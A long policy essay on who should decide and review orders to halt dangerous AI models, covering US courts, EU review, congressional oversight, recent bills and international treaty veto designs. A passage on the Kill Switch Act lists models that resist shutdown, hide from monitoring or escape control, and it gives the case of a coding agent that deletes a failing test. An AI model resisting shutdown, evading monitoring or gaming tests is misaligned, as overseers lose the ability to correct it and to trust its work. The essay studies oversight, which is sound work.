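An invented example shows what the choice between court approval before a halt and review afterward depends on. Suppose officials are right about the danger half the time. A dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each day of causing $10 billion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million a day. Halting a harmless model costs its users $20 million a day. If a judge takes 12 hours to rule on an order and never errs, the wait costs $25 million on average (0.5 × 0.5 days × $100 million a day). If officials halt first and a court lifts the needless orders after ten days, the average cost is $100 million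 (0.5 × 10 days × $20 million a day).

Prior approval therefore leads to smaller losses in this example, but the losses would be equal if the later review took only two and a half days. If the possible damage were a hundred times greater, as it might be with a pandemic, halting first would lead to smaller losses even if the review took eight months. It is also unrealistic to assume that the judge never makes a mistake, particularly after 12 hours with technical evidence that perhaps only the government has had time to prepare.

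Perez had two language models code 1,213 incidents of harm from AI. In their coding, nobody had stopped the system in about 80 percent of the incidents, which suggests that failing to stop a system is common. This does not show that needless stops are rare, because a collection of incidents in which AI caused harm would mostly leave them out.

Ordinary litigation is too slow to provide effective review after the fact. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to reject Anthropic's emergency request for a stay, longer than the June order lasted. Once officials lift an order, a court may dismiss the case because there is nothing left to decide. American judges can make an exception for measures that are too short-lived to review and likely to recur, but a company has to persuade them to.

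Aviation law provides faster review. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, whether there was really an emergency. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. Another useful feature comes from surveillance law, where the US attorney general can start emergency surveillance without a court order but must apply for one within seven days.

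A good rule for AI would combine the two. Officials could suspend a model immediately, but the order would lapse after seven days unless a court confirmed it. The government would have to bring the case, so a small developer would not need to find lawyers overnight, and a company could not agree to skip the review in exchange for getting its model back. The judge should hear from the developer and someone who represents its users, and should have an independent expert who can run the preserved model. For an unreleased model that is safely contained, officials could usually ask the judge first, because nobody outside the company is using it yet. Officials should always need the judge's approval before deleting weights.

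Seven days may be too few for a judge to understand a complicated model, and a frightened judge might confirm whatever officials propose. The statute should therefore make each confirmation temporary and require the government to prove its case, instead of requiring the company to prove that its model is safe.

### Challenging the European Commission

Before the European Commission restricts a general-purpose model, it must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment. In an urgent case it can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly reconsider the restriction. In either case, courts can review the restriction afterwards.

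The provider usually has two months to ask the EU's General Court in Luxembourg to annul the decision, and can appeal the court's ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. Because a provider that refuses the Commission's request risks a fine, the judges would probably treat the request as a reviewable decision. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul a restriction but not replace it with a milder one.

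EU judges allow the Commission some discretion on complex technical questions, but they still check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete, and that it supports the conclusion. This is closer to Lin's approach than to the D.C. Circuit's, though the EU courts have not yet ruled on a restriction of an AI model.

A lawsuit does not suspend the restriction, so the provider has to ask the court's president for a suspension. It must show a plausible case, a risk of serious and irreparable harm, and a balance of interests in its favour. Lost revenue rarely counts as irreparable, because money can usually make up for it. In March 2004 the Commission ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without its media player, and that December the court's president refused to suspend the order. The judgment, which largely went against Microsoft, came in September 2007, three and a half years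 after the order, and an AI model would be long obsolete by then.

If the provider settles by offering commitments, it has little reason to sue. Its customers would struggle to sue in its place, because they must show that a decision addressed to the provider concerns them directly and individually. A hospital that lost the model it used to read scans would be in the same position as thousands of other customers, so the court would probably dismiss its case without considering whether the restriction was justified.

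## Reporting to legislatures and control by them

Elected politicians should judge whether a halt order was wise, and not just lawful. Defenders of secret emergency bodies often reply that politicians don't know enough to do this. In the 1980s, the American political scientist Robert Dahl answered the same claim about nuclear weapons.

### Dahl's case against guardians

In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), Dahl argued that Americans had never really controlled their country's nuclear strategy. Presidents, advisers and military planners had decided which weapons to build and where to aim them, with little involvement from voters or even from most of Congress. A public can delegate a decision to specialists and keep the power to take it back, but Dahl thought Americans had given up that power.

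Robert Dahl called the alternative to democracy guardianship, meaning rule by a minority that supposedly knows best. Plato defended it in the *Republic*. Nuclear weapons are about the strongest modern case for it, because the subject is complicated and secret and a mistake could be irreversible. All three conditions also apply to a dangerous AI model.

Dahl argued that technical knowledge is necessary for these decisions but cannot settle how much risk to accept, or for whose benefit. He was replying to defenders of guardianship, who assume that the decisions are technical and that people with the right training would make them correctly. For example, experts might all agree that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill a million people, and that it will certainly save 1,500 lives through better medical care. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so on average the model would save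 500 more people than it helped kill. Someone might still reject that risk, and no further test of the model could prove that person wrong.

Another assumption is that we can identify the experts. Dahl asked who would choose them, and by what test. A patient who relies on a doctor's judgment can still refuse the operation, but citizens ruled by guardians cannot refuse their decisions. In AI, specialists disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and many of those who know a model best work for the company that sells it.

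Guardians would also have to be trustworthy. Knowing what is good for the public does not make someone want to do it, and Dahl saw nothing reassuring in the record of modern dictatorships that claimed special knowledge.

Dahl's argument is about nuclear policy more than the order to fire. Nobody expects Congress to vote while missiles are in the air, and an official who finds a model attacking hospitals should not have to wait for a vote either. But legislators can decide in advance what kinds of danger justify halting a system and check afterwards whether the official followed those rules. Dahl doubted that existing legislatures would be enough. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he suggested that about a thousand randomly chosen citizens could study a difficult issue for perhaps a year and then announce what they thought should be done.

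### The two bills from July

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would set rules for halting a model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the other, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

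The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, eight days before the order against Anthropic. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework so far but said it overrode too many state laws. Bullock also argued that the improvised June order showed why Congress had to legislate. Bullock's list of the draft's main safety provisions does not include an emergency power, but the FRONTIER Act, introduced six weeks after the order, contains one.

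| | Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence | Commerce Secretary, after consulting a new under secretary for AI security |
| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred: a model resists shutdown, hides from monitoring, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from listed causes |
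| Burden of proof | Not stated | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at a hearing inside the department |
| Duration | No limit | Provisional order: up to 45 days. Final order: 90 days, renewable on a new finding |
| Does a challenge stay the order? | A request for reconsideration does not; the bill has no rule for a court case | No, unless the court suspends a final order |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | Federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
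| Report to Congress | Required, with no deadline | Within three days, to four committees, plus a report every six months |
| What stays confidential | Nonpublic information from the company | Redacted parts of final orders; provisional orders need not be published |

The trigger in the Kill Switch Act is too narrow in one way and too broad in another. It requires an incident that has already happened outside structured testing, so Amazon's warning in June would probably not have counted. But the Act's definition of losing control covers any case where a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Taken literally, that includes a coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so a shutdown over something so minor would be hard to defend, but the Secretary would still have the power to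 intervene.

The FRONTIER Act sets a numerical emergency threshold but leaves a harder judgment to private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. They would assess whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the risk. Accepting that risk for those benefits is the gamble in the example above, and on Dahl's view an auditor has no special competence to decide whether to take it.

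A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and courts could not review it until the Secretary issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, that review would never happen. The June order, at 18 days, would have fit within the limit, and the department would not have had to publish it. The company and the four congressional committees would be the only outsiders with a right to see the reasons for such a short order.

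Those committees would hear less about decisions not to act. A verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill does not require the Secretary to tell Congress about a warning that led to no order. Another Moran bill would partly fill this gap. It would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders and committee chairs of the most serious AI incidents within 48 hours, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

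According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the emergency power would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems aimed at improvised orders like the one in June, but it would stop them only if officials gave that reason. Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, and a future Commerce Secretary could do the same.

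### The newer proposals

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three later proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main power | Block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Set standards, block releases and issue emergency halt orders | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |
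| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Backers | Trahan; Obernolte has not formally joined | Two Democrats and one Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |

Models can usually run until an official finds a reason to halt them, but under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a model would stay off until an official approved it. A slow regulator could therefore keep a model offline without issuing an order. A duty to report halt orders to Congress would not cover these delays, so a licensing law should also require reports on refusals and on applications that have waited too long.

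The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. For more than a year, the Secretary might halt models without the testing system that is supposed to inform such decisions. The sponsors want the emergency power to cover models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The announcement promises due process but does not specify who would have to prove the danger or how long an order could last.

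Trahan's revision would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both changes would give Congress more to ask about while it has time, before an emergency.

### An order under the Kill Switch Act

Suppose the Secretary of Homeland Security orders a company to shut down a model at 9 am on Monday, 1 March 2027. The case could proceed as follows under the U.S. House of Representatives bill. The last two dates assume that the D.C. Circuit moves as fast as it did in Anthropic's expedited supply-chain case.

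| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect. The company must stop the model, preserve the weights and notify users as soon as practicable |
| 3 March, 9 am | Last chance to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The model stays off |
| 8 March | The Secretary's answer is due. Silence counts as a refusal |
| 9 March | The company petitions the D.C. Circuit. It could have waited until 30 April |
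| 8 April | The court rules on whether to suspend the order during the case |
| 25 September | The court decides the case |
| No fixed date | The Secretary reports to Congress |

Forty-eight hours is very little time to prepare a technical reply, especially as the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company any evidence. Because silence counts as a refusal, the company at least has a definite date by which it knows the outcome. But the Secretary can also refuse a detailed request without a written reply, which would leave the judges with no reply to examine.

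The company has 60 days to file, but the court has no deadline. The 60 days start with the order, so a company that waited for the Secretary's answer would have 53 days left. Defying the order in the meantime could cost up to $20 million a day in penalties.

Congress would almost certainly learn of the shutdown from the news, because the company would have to tell its users, but it would need an explanation from the Secretary. Without a deadline, the explanation might arrive after the court's judgment, and the Secretary could always say that it was still being prepared. The FRONTIER Act's three-day limit shows that a short deadline is possible. Officials rarely understand an incident fully by the third day, so a brief notice within three days and a full report after 30 days would suit an emergency better than either bill's arrangement.

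### What Congress could do with the report

The report would have to cover the Secretary's finding, the measures ordered and the company's identity. It would not have to include the evidence, the milder options officials rejected, or the advice of the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The bill doesn't name a committee to receive the report.

A committee could still use the report to decide whom to question and which documents to demand. If officials refused, it could issue a subpoena, but enforcing one against the executive is slow. In April 2019 the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. He did not testify until June 2021, after litigation and a change of president.

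Congress would have to pass a law to cancel the order outright. The next Senate will have 56 Democrats, so they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member voted. Democrats would be 11 votes short in the Senate and, with at least 259 seats in the House, at most 31 short there.

Congress has more leverage through spending bills, because a president who vetoes one also loses the money. In June 1973 Congress attached a ban on bombing Cambodia to a funding bill. President Nixon vetoed it, but Congress was ready to add the ban to other bills that the government needed to stay open, and he accepted a cutoff date of 15 August. The bombing, which had begun in secret in 1969, stopped on that day. Congress could similarly forbid the Department of Homeland Security to spend anything on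 enforcing a particular halt order, but the order would remain legally in force, so a company that restarted its model would be taking a risk.

The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials. That takes only a simple majority, so the Democrats could do it alone. The FRONTIER Act would weaken this power by letting the Commerce Secretary appoint the under secretary for AI security. Senators who want some influence over the person who advises on halting models should make the post subject to confirmation.

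Congress can remove a cabinet secretary through impeachment, but has never done so. The House impeached Alejandro Mayorkas, the Secretary of Homeland Security, by 214 votes to 213 in February 2024, mainly over immigration. The Senate dismissed the charges two months later without a full trial. Because removal requires two-thirds of the senators present, Congress could plausibly use it against a corrupt secretary but not against one who issued a mistaken halt order.

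### How legislatures have checked secret decisions

Legislators can make little use of these powers when they cannot discuss what they know. American presidents must report covert operations to the intelligence committees of Congress, but in extraordinary circumstances they may limit the report to eight members: the party leaders in each chamber, and the chair and senior minority-party member of each intelligence committee.

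The Bush administration used similarly small briefings for its warrantless surveillance programme after September 2001. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, attended one in July 2003. That day he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting staff or experts. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope. The public learned of his objection only after the *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005.

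The briefing let the administration say it had informed Congress, while Rockefeller could neither check what he heard nor rally opposition to it. The eight legislators became part of the guardianship but knew less than its other members. Congress tightened the rules in 2010, and the president must now give written reasons for limiting a briefing, tell the rest of the committee in general terms that one took place, and reconsider the limit within 180 days, which is far too long for a halt order.

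Legislators oversee agencies better when they have staff and documents. From 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee's staff examined more than six million pages of CIA records on the interrogation of terrorism suspects. Their summary, published in December 2014, concluded that the agency had repeatedly misled the White House and Congress about how well its methods worked. The CIA disputed much of this, but the findings were based on its own records. The programme had ended before the investigation began, so the investigation could correct the historical record but came too late to change the agency's conduct.

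Britain gives the task to a permanent body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. They can see highly classified material, but ministers may withhold some of it. The committee normally examines only past operations, and it must send its reports to the prime minister before publishing them.

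In October 2019, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent Boris Johnson a report on Russian activity in Britain. He did not clear it for release before the December election, and no committee existed in the new Parliament until the following July. The government wanted Chris Grayling to chair it, but the members elected another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with opposition votes. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary group, and the committee published the report within a week. Choosing its own chair helped, but voters had gone to the polls without seeing the finished report. A committee overseeing halt orders should be able to publish at least its conclusions without the executive's permission.

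The War Powers Resolution of 1973 instead sets a deadline that applies without a vote in Congress. A president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and withdraw them after 60 days, or 90 if needed for a safe withdrawal, unless Congress authorises the operation. Presidents have sent well over a hundred reports, but in nearly all of them they avoided citing the clause that starts the 60-day period. In 2011 the Obama administration continued air operations over Libya past the limit, arguing that they did not amount to "hostilities".

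The deadline in the FRONTIER Act is harder to avoid because it runs from the date the department serves the order, which the company knows. But officials could act without an order. The government's request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 in June was not an order, and neither was the telephone demand to Anthropic. The bill would let a developer sue over an action that bypassed its procedure, but a company that complies to stay on good terms with the government is unlikely to sue. Requiring officials to report every request to delay or restrict a model would deal with this better, and they would find it easier to comply if the company also had to report the request.

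### What the next Congress has promised

Congress did little with these ideas in 2026. In *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report that Republican senators blocked attempts in September to fast-track two AI safety bills. That month Obernolte hoped that the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and that the House could vote on a combined AI bill in December (in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow"). By early December, Trahan was promoting a revised version without him.

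Democrats take over both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and have promised many investigations. Senator Ed Markey suggested after the election that there would be many subpoenas, Lau and colleagues report. The subjects include Nvidia, exports of AI chips, companies' disclosure of safety incidents, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. The June halt order is not prominent in these plans. This is a pity, because Congress could still obtain the evidence behind the order and publish what no longer needs protection.

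Some likely committee leaders have more specific plans. Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants federal safety standards, continuous testing and compulsory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She also proposes a direct line to China for AI emergencies. Her committee is one of the four that would receive orders under the FRONTIER Act. There is some Republican support too. Brett Guthrie, the outgoing Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*.

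It is less clear who in Congress would do the work. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, has not ruled out a special House committee on AI, but some incoming chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Senators have not decided whether to create a new committee either, AP reports. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond quickly when systems malfunction and advise Congress on the causes. The caucus is an informal group and cannot issue subpoenas, so it would depend on companies and agencies to cooperate voluntarily.

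The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946, is a precedent for a specialised committee. It had nine members from each chamber, and the Atomic Energy Commission was required to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee had expert staff, access to secrets and the power to write legislation, which would have solved most of Rockefeller's problems. But its members came to see themselves as promoters of nuclear power as well as its overseers, and Congress abolished it in 1977 and divided its work among several committees. An AI committee with rotating members would be less likely to become a promoter of the technology it oversees, but it would lose some expertise with every rotation.

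Most of these proposals would put the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, in charge. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions in that office. According to Hashim and colleagues, he is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December as part of the inquiry into Nvidia. Any senator there could also ask him what evidence he had on 12 June.

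## Votes, vetoes and exit in proposed international AI bodies

Congress can question Lutnick because he serves a government that it funds. An international AI body would have no parliament above it, so its accountability would depend largely on its voting rules and on whether a state that dislikes a decision can leave. Governments debated this for atomic energy in 1946 and could not agree on the veto.

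### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, made up of the Security Council's members and Canada. A new international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with uranium mining, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up in stages as the controls came into force.

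Baruch thought fear of the bomb would not stop governments from using it, so his plan had to provide "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*). But a permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic violations and keep it for everything else. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, in a passage that Evatt, Australia's external affairs minister, cabled home (*Evatt to Chifley and Makin*).

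The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, as the US ambassador in Moscow reported (Smith (1946)). The Soviet Union insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control and said that Baruch's plan violated the Charter. Its diplomats later described the proposed authority as a trust that the United States would run through a majority it could always count on.

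They had a point about the majority, since the commission adopted the plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). Even friendly delegates had privately called the veto clause "unrealistic" (Time's *International*), and by December only Australia and Brazil still backed Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown (Time's *Atomic Age*). The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto the proposal to limit its veto. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* gives that as the reason the plan failed.

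The veto clause may not be the only reason the Baruch Plan failed. The Soviet Union was already rushing to build its own bomb, and it officially abstained because the plan did not prohibit the weapon, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*. It might have refused any plan that allowed foreign inspectors.

The clause may also have been unnecessary. Baruch's plan grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, which relied on warning instead of punishment. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have time to respond. Acheson thought the punishment clause added nothing and would probably prevent Soviet agreement. Only a war could punish a great power, and countries would not let a commission vote decide whether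 they fought one.

### The atomic agency's board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, got the much smaller job of promoting civilian nuclear power and inspecting nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 member governments, each with one vote. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and a conference of all IAEA members elects the other 22 for two-year terms. The budget needs a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority of those voting decides most other questions, and nobody has a veto.

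If inspectors find that a state has broken its commitments, the board can demand that it comply, cut off the agency's assistance and report the case to the Security Council. Any sanctions would have to come from the Council or from individual governments.

In 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and in May 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The agency's board voted 17 to 6 the next month, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against the referral but could not veto it. The Council discussed the case behind closed doors in July and took no action.

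The arrangement dropped Baruch's plan for punishment and kept something closer to Acheson's idea of a warning. A majority of governments can publicly establish that a state has cheated, even if a great power objects, but the great powers still control what happens next.

### Who decides under the AI proposals

Several people want to revive the Baruch Plan's approach for AI. Guerreschi, who heads a coalition of non-governmental organisations, is campaigning for a US–China treaty explicitly inspired by the plan. Three papers describe in more detail how such institutions might work, but they differ greatly on voting.

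*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that build on each other. National regulators would oversee the largest training runs, and an International AI Agency would set common standards and monitor compliance. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export the best AI chips to countries that the agency had not certified. This agreement is modelled on the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which restricts nuclear exports in a similar way. Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would build frontier models in a joint project.

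Belfield does not settle how the agency would vote. For the joint project, he considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by financial contribution, but expects the US government to reject all three because it could face gridlock or be outvoted. He thinks the United States would more likely make the decisions and consult the others. Allies could still object or leave, and they have some leverage because the chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea.

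Members of the chip agreement do not need a vote to punish a country that breaks the rules. They stop selling it chips, and because chips become outdated within a few years, the country falls behind. But this works poorly against the United States, which leads the agreement, and it will work less well against China as Chinese companies make more of their own chips.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, has published a complete draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the threshold in several American proposals. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the treaty. According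 to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the Council might never have any other members.

The council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions by the technical body that does the daily work. The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and either can refuse.

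Under the draft, a rival country can block a training run before it starts, but the host country can veto a later order to pause it. For example, an American inspector can stop a Chinese run from starting by withholding a signature. If the technical body later sees something alarming and orders a pause, China can veto the order.

Inspections have the same weakness. The United States or China could block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because such inspections need the council's consensus. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the default. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused votes. They also compare their council to the atomic agency's board, which has 35 members and no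 veto.

The draft partly compensates by letting each superpower use its own intelligence services to verify compliance. It also lets any party sabotage or bomb facilities without a vote if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence there. Such an attack should normally be a last resort, and the attacker must publish its reasons. The council then reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. But the council decides by consensus, so it could not condemn an American or Chinese attack unless the attacker agreed.

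In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) concentrates on how a treaty would end, and finds that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties surveyed sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Finke proposes limiting training for five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The signatories would have to accept those conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

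Under Finke's plan, a deadlock eventually lifts the limits, so a government that wants to resume training only has to keep refusing to agree. The MIRI draft keeps its ordinary limits in place indefinitely if there is a deadlock.

| Proposal | Who votes | Who can block | Who reviews | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Not settled | Chip-producing states, in practice | The agency monitors; members can reassess a state that complies again | No end date |
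| Belfield's joint project | Probably nobody; the US government decides | The United States | Congress and the courts, if they are given a strong role | Allies and companies can withdraw |
| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Either one | The same two countries; a conference of all parties meets every three years | Unlimited; withdrawal takes 12 months |
| Finke | All signatories | Any signatory can reject the conditions for relaxing the limits | A new organisation proposes the conditions | After five years, or seven if extended; withdrawal takes four months |

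Finke set the withdrawal period at four months, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members would have time to respond if an outsider started catching up. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues worry more about the state that leaves. During its 12 months' notice, that state would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and other parties could still attack it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence.

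A superpower seems unlikely to comply with that. North Korea announced in 1993 that it was leaving the NPT, suspended the decision shortly before it would have taken effect, and withdrew again in 2003. Many governments do not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop it.

### Giving every party a switch

Engineers may be able to build the veto into the chips. In one design, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto", the chips for a large training run start only after every party approves the run with a cryptographic key. In another, a chip slows down or stops unless a foreign government regularly renews its licence. Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, which they left out of their draft, in which American and Chinese officials install kill switches in each other's data centres and either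 side can permanently shut off the other's chips.

These designs solve the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because a government could act against a great power without winning a vote. Leaving the treaty would achieve little, since the chips would stop working. Finke assumes that there are no switches for disabling chips, in which case a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

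But a government that holds a switch can use it without explaining why. It could halt a rival's hospitals and banks over a trade dispute, or disable the rival's AI just before a military attack. The switch would also give each government a strong reason to secretly build chips without it, and hackers a strong reason to steal the keys.

An invented example shows how much the number of keys matters. Suppose five governments hold one key each. Each government recognises a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and mistakes a harmless one for dangerous 5 percent of the time, independently of the others.

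| Governments needed to halt a model | Dangerous models halted | Harmless models halted |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | More than 99.9 percent | 23 percent |
| Any three | 94 percent | 0.1 percent |
| All five | 33 percent | Almost none |

A simple majority does best here, though great powers are most likely to reject it. The figures also overstate how well it works, because governments share intelligence, repeat each other's mistakes and vote with their allies. If the country that hosts the company always votes no, a rule requiring all five votes would never halt anything.

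A single government could instead have the power to stop a run for a few days, after which the chips would restart unless a majority confirmed the halt. That would limit the damage from a malicious or mistaken order and force the government that gave it to show somebody its evidence. An expiring licence would suit this better than a kill switch, because it can be renewed after a mistake.

### Plans at the UN

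The UN's own proposals have avoided this kind of power, but governments have still resisted them. In 2023 Guterres proposed an Emergency Platform, a procedure for bringing together governments, international agencies, companies and experts after a shock that affected much of the world. His examples included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace, so a serious AI incident could have qualified. The General Assembly would have given the Secretary-General standing authority to decide, after consulting governments, when to convene the platform and whether to extend it.

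The platform could have coordinated a response but not ordered anyone to act. Several governments still objected that it could intrude on national sovereignty and on the work of existing bodies, including the Security Council. They also objected to letting one official decide what counted as a global shock, a reasonable concern given how long emergency powers can last when the same person declares and renews them. In the Pact for the Future, which the Assembly adopted in September 2024, member states asked the Secretary-General to look for improvements within his existing authority and did not grant him the new authority.

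In November 2026, Guterres called for an AI framework with independent oversight, which he wants countries to develop within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The General Assembly could create an oversight body by majority vote, and no state could veto it. The body could investigate incidents and publish its findings, much as the UN's scientific panel on AI already assesses evidence. But its conclusions would bind companies or governments only through a treaty or a Security Council decision, and the United States could refuse the treaty or veto the decision.

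A year is also very short. The atomic agency's first inspection rules covered only small reactors, and Belfield notes that it took 13 years to agree on its model inspection agreement.

### Crisis powers drafted in advance

Wilkinson and colleagues, who want treaty texts ready before an AI crisis, expect the crisis to "weaken vetoes" because refusing to act would suddenly be worse for governments than cooperating. Chatham House cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of powerful greenhouse gases. The United States had a full draft years before other governments were ready to accept it.

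A ready-made AI treaty would fix its main obligations in advance and let some parts be adapted to the type of crisis. It would use existing enforcement bodies where possible. National crisis powers would let governments demand data from companies and temporarily restrict their systems, within limits set by courts. These powers would take effect automatically once the agreed conditions were met.

Even if a treaty provision takes effect "automatically", someone has to decide whether its conditions have been met. If the condition is that a model has escaped its developer's control, the developer may be the only one who knows. The treaty would therefore need to specify who makes that decision and allow someone else to challenge it.

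Chatham House would also leave difficult questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments are ready to approve the treaty. This makes drafting easier but postpones the question that divided the governments in 1946. Governments would do better to settle the voting rule early, while none of them knows whose company will cause the crisis. If an American model has already attacked other countries' hospitals, the United States will judge every proposed rule by what it would do to that model. But governments that agree early may sign a text they never expect to use, then abandon it when it starts to work against their interests.

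### Whether a body can do without a veto

There is a simple argument that no international body can control the strongest states. The body needs the United States and China as members. Neither will join unless it can block decisions against itself, and the body cannot control a state with that power.

The body needs both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Allies that control parts of the chip supply chain could in theory pressure Washington, but Belfield doubts they would, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American protection.

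Great powers sometimes join international bodies that give them no veto. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose governing council decides important matters by a two-thirds majority. None of them has a veto there, or even a guaranteed seat, and Russia lost its place in an election in 2023. The five also sit on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency without a veto, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets them keep their nuclear weapons, so the board has little to enforce against them.

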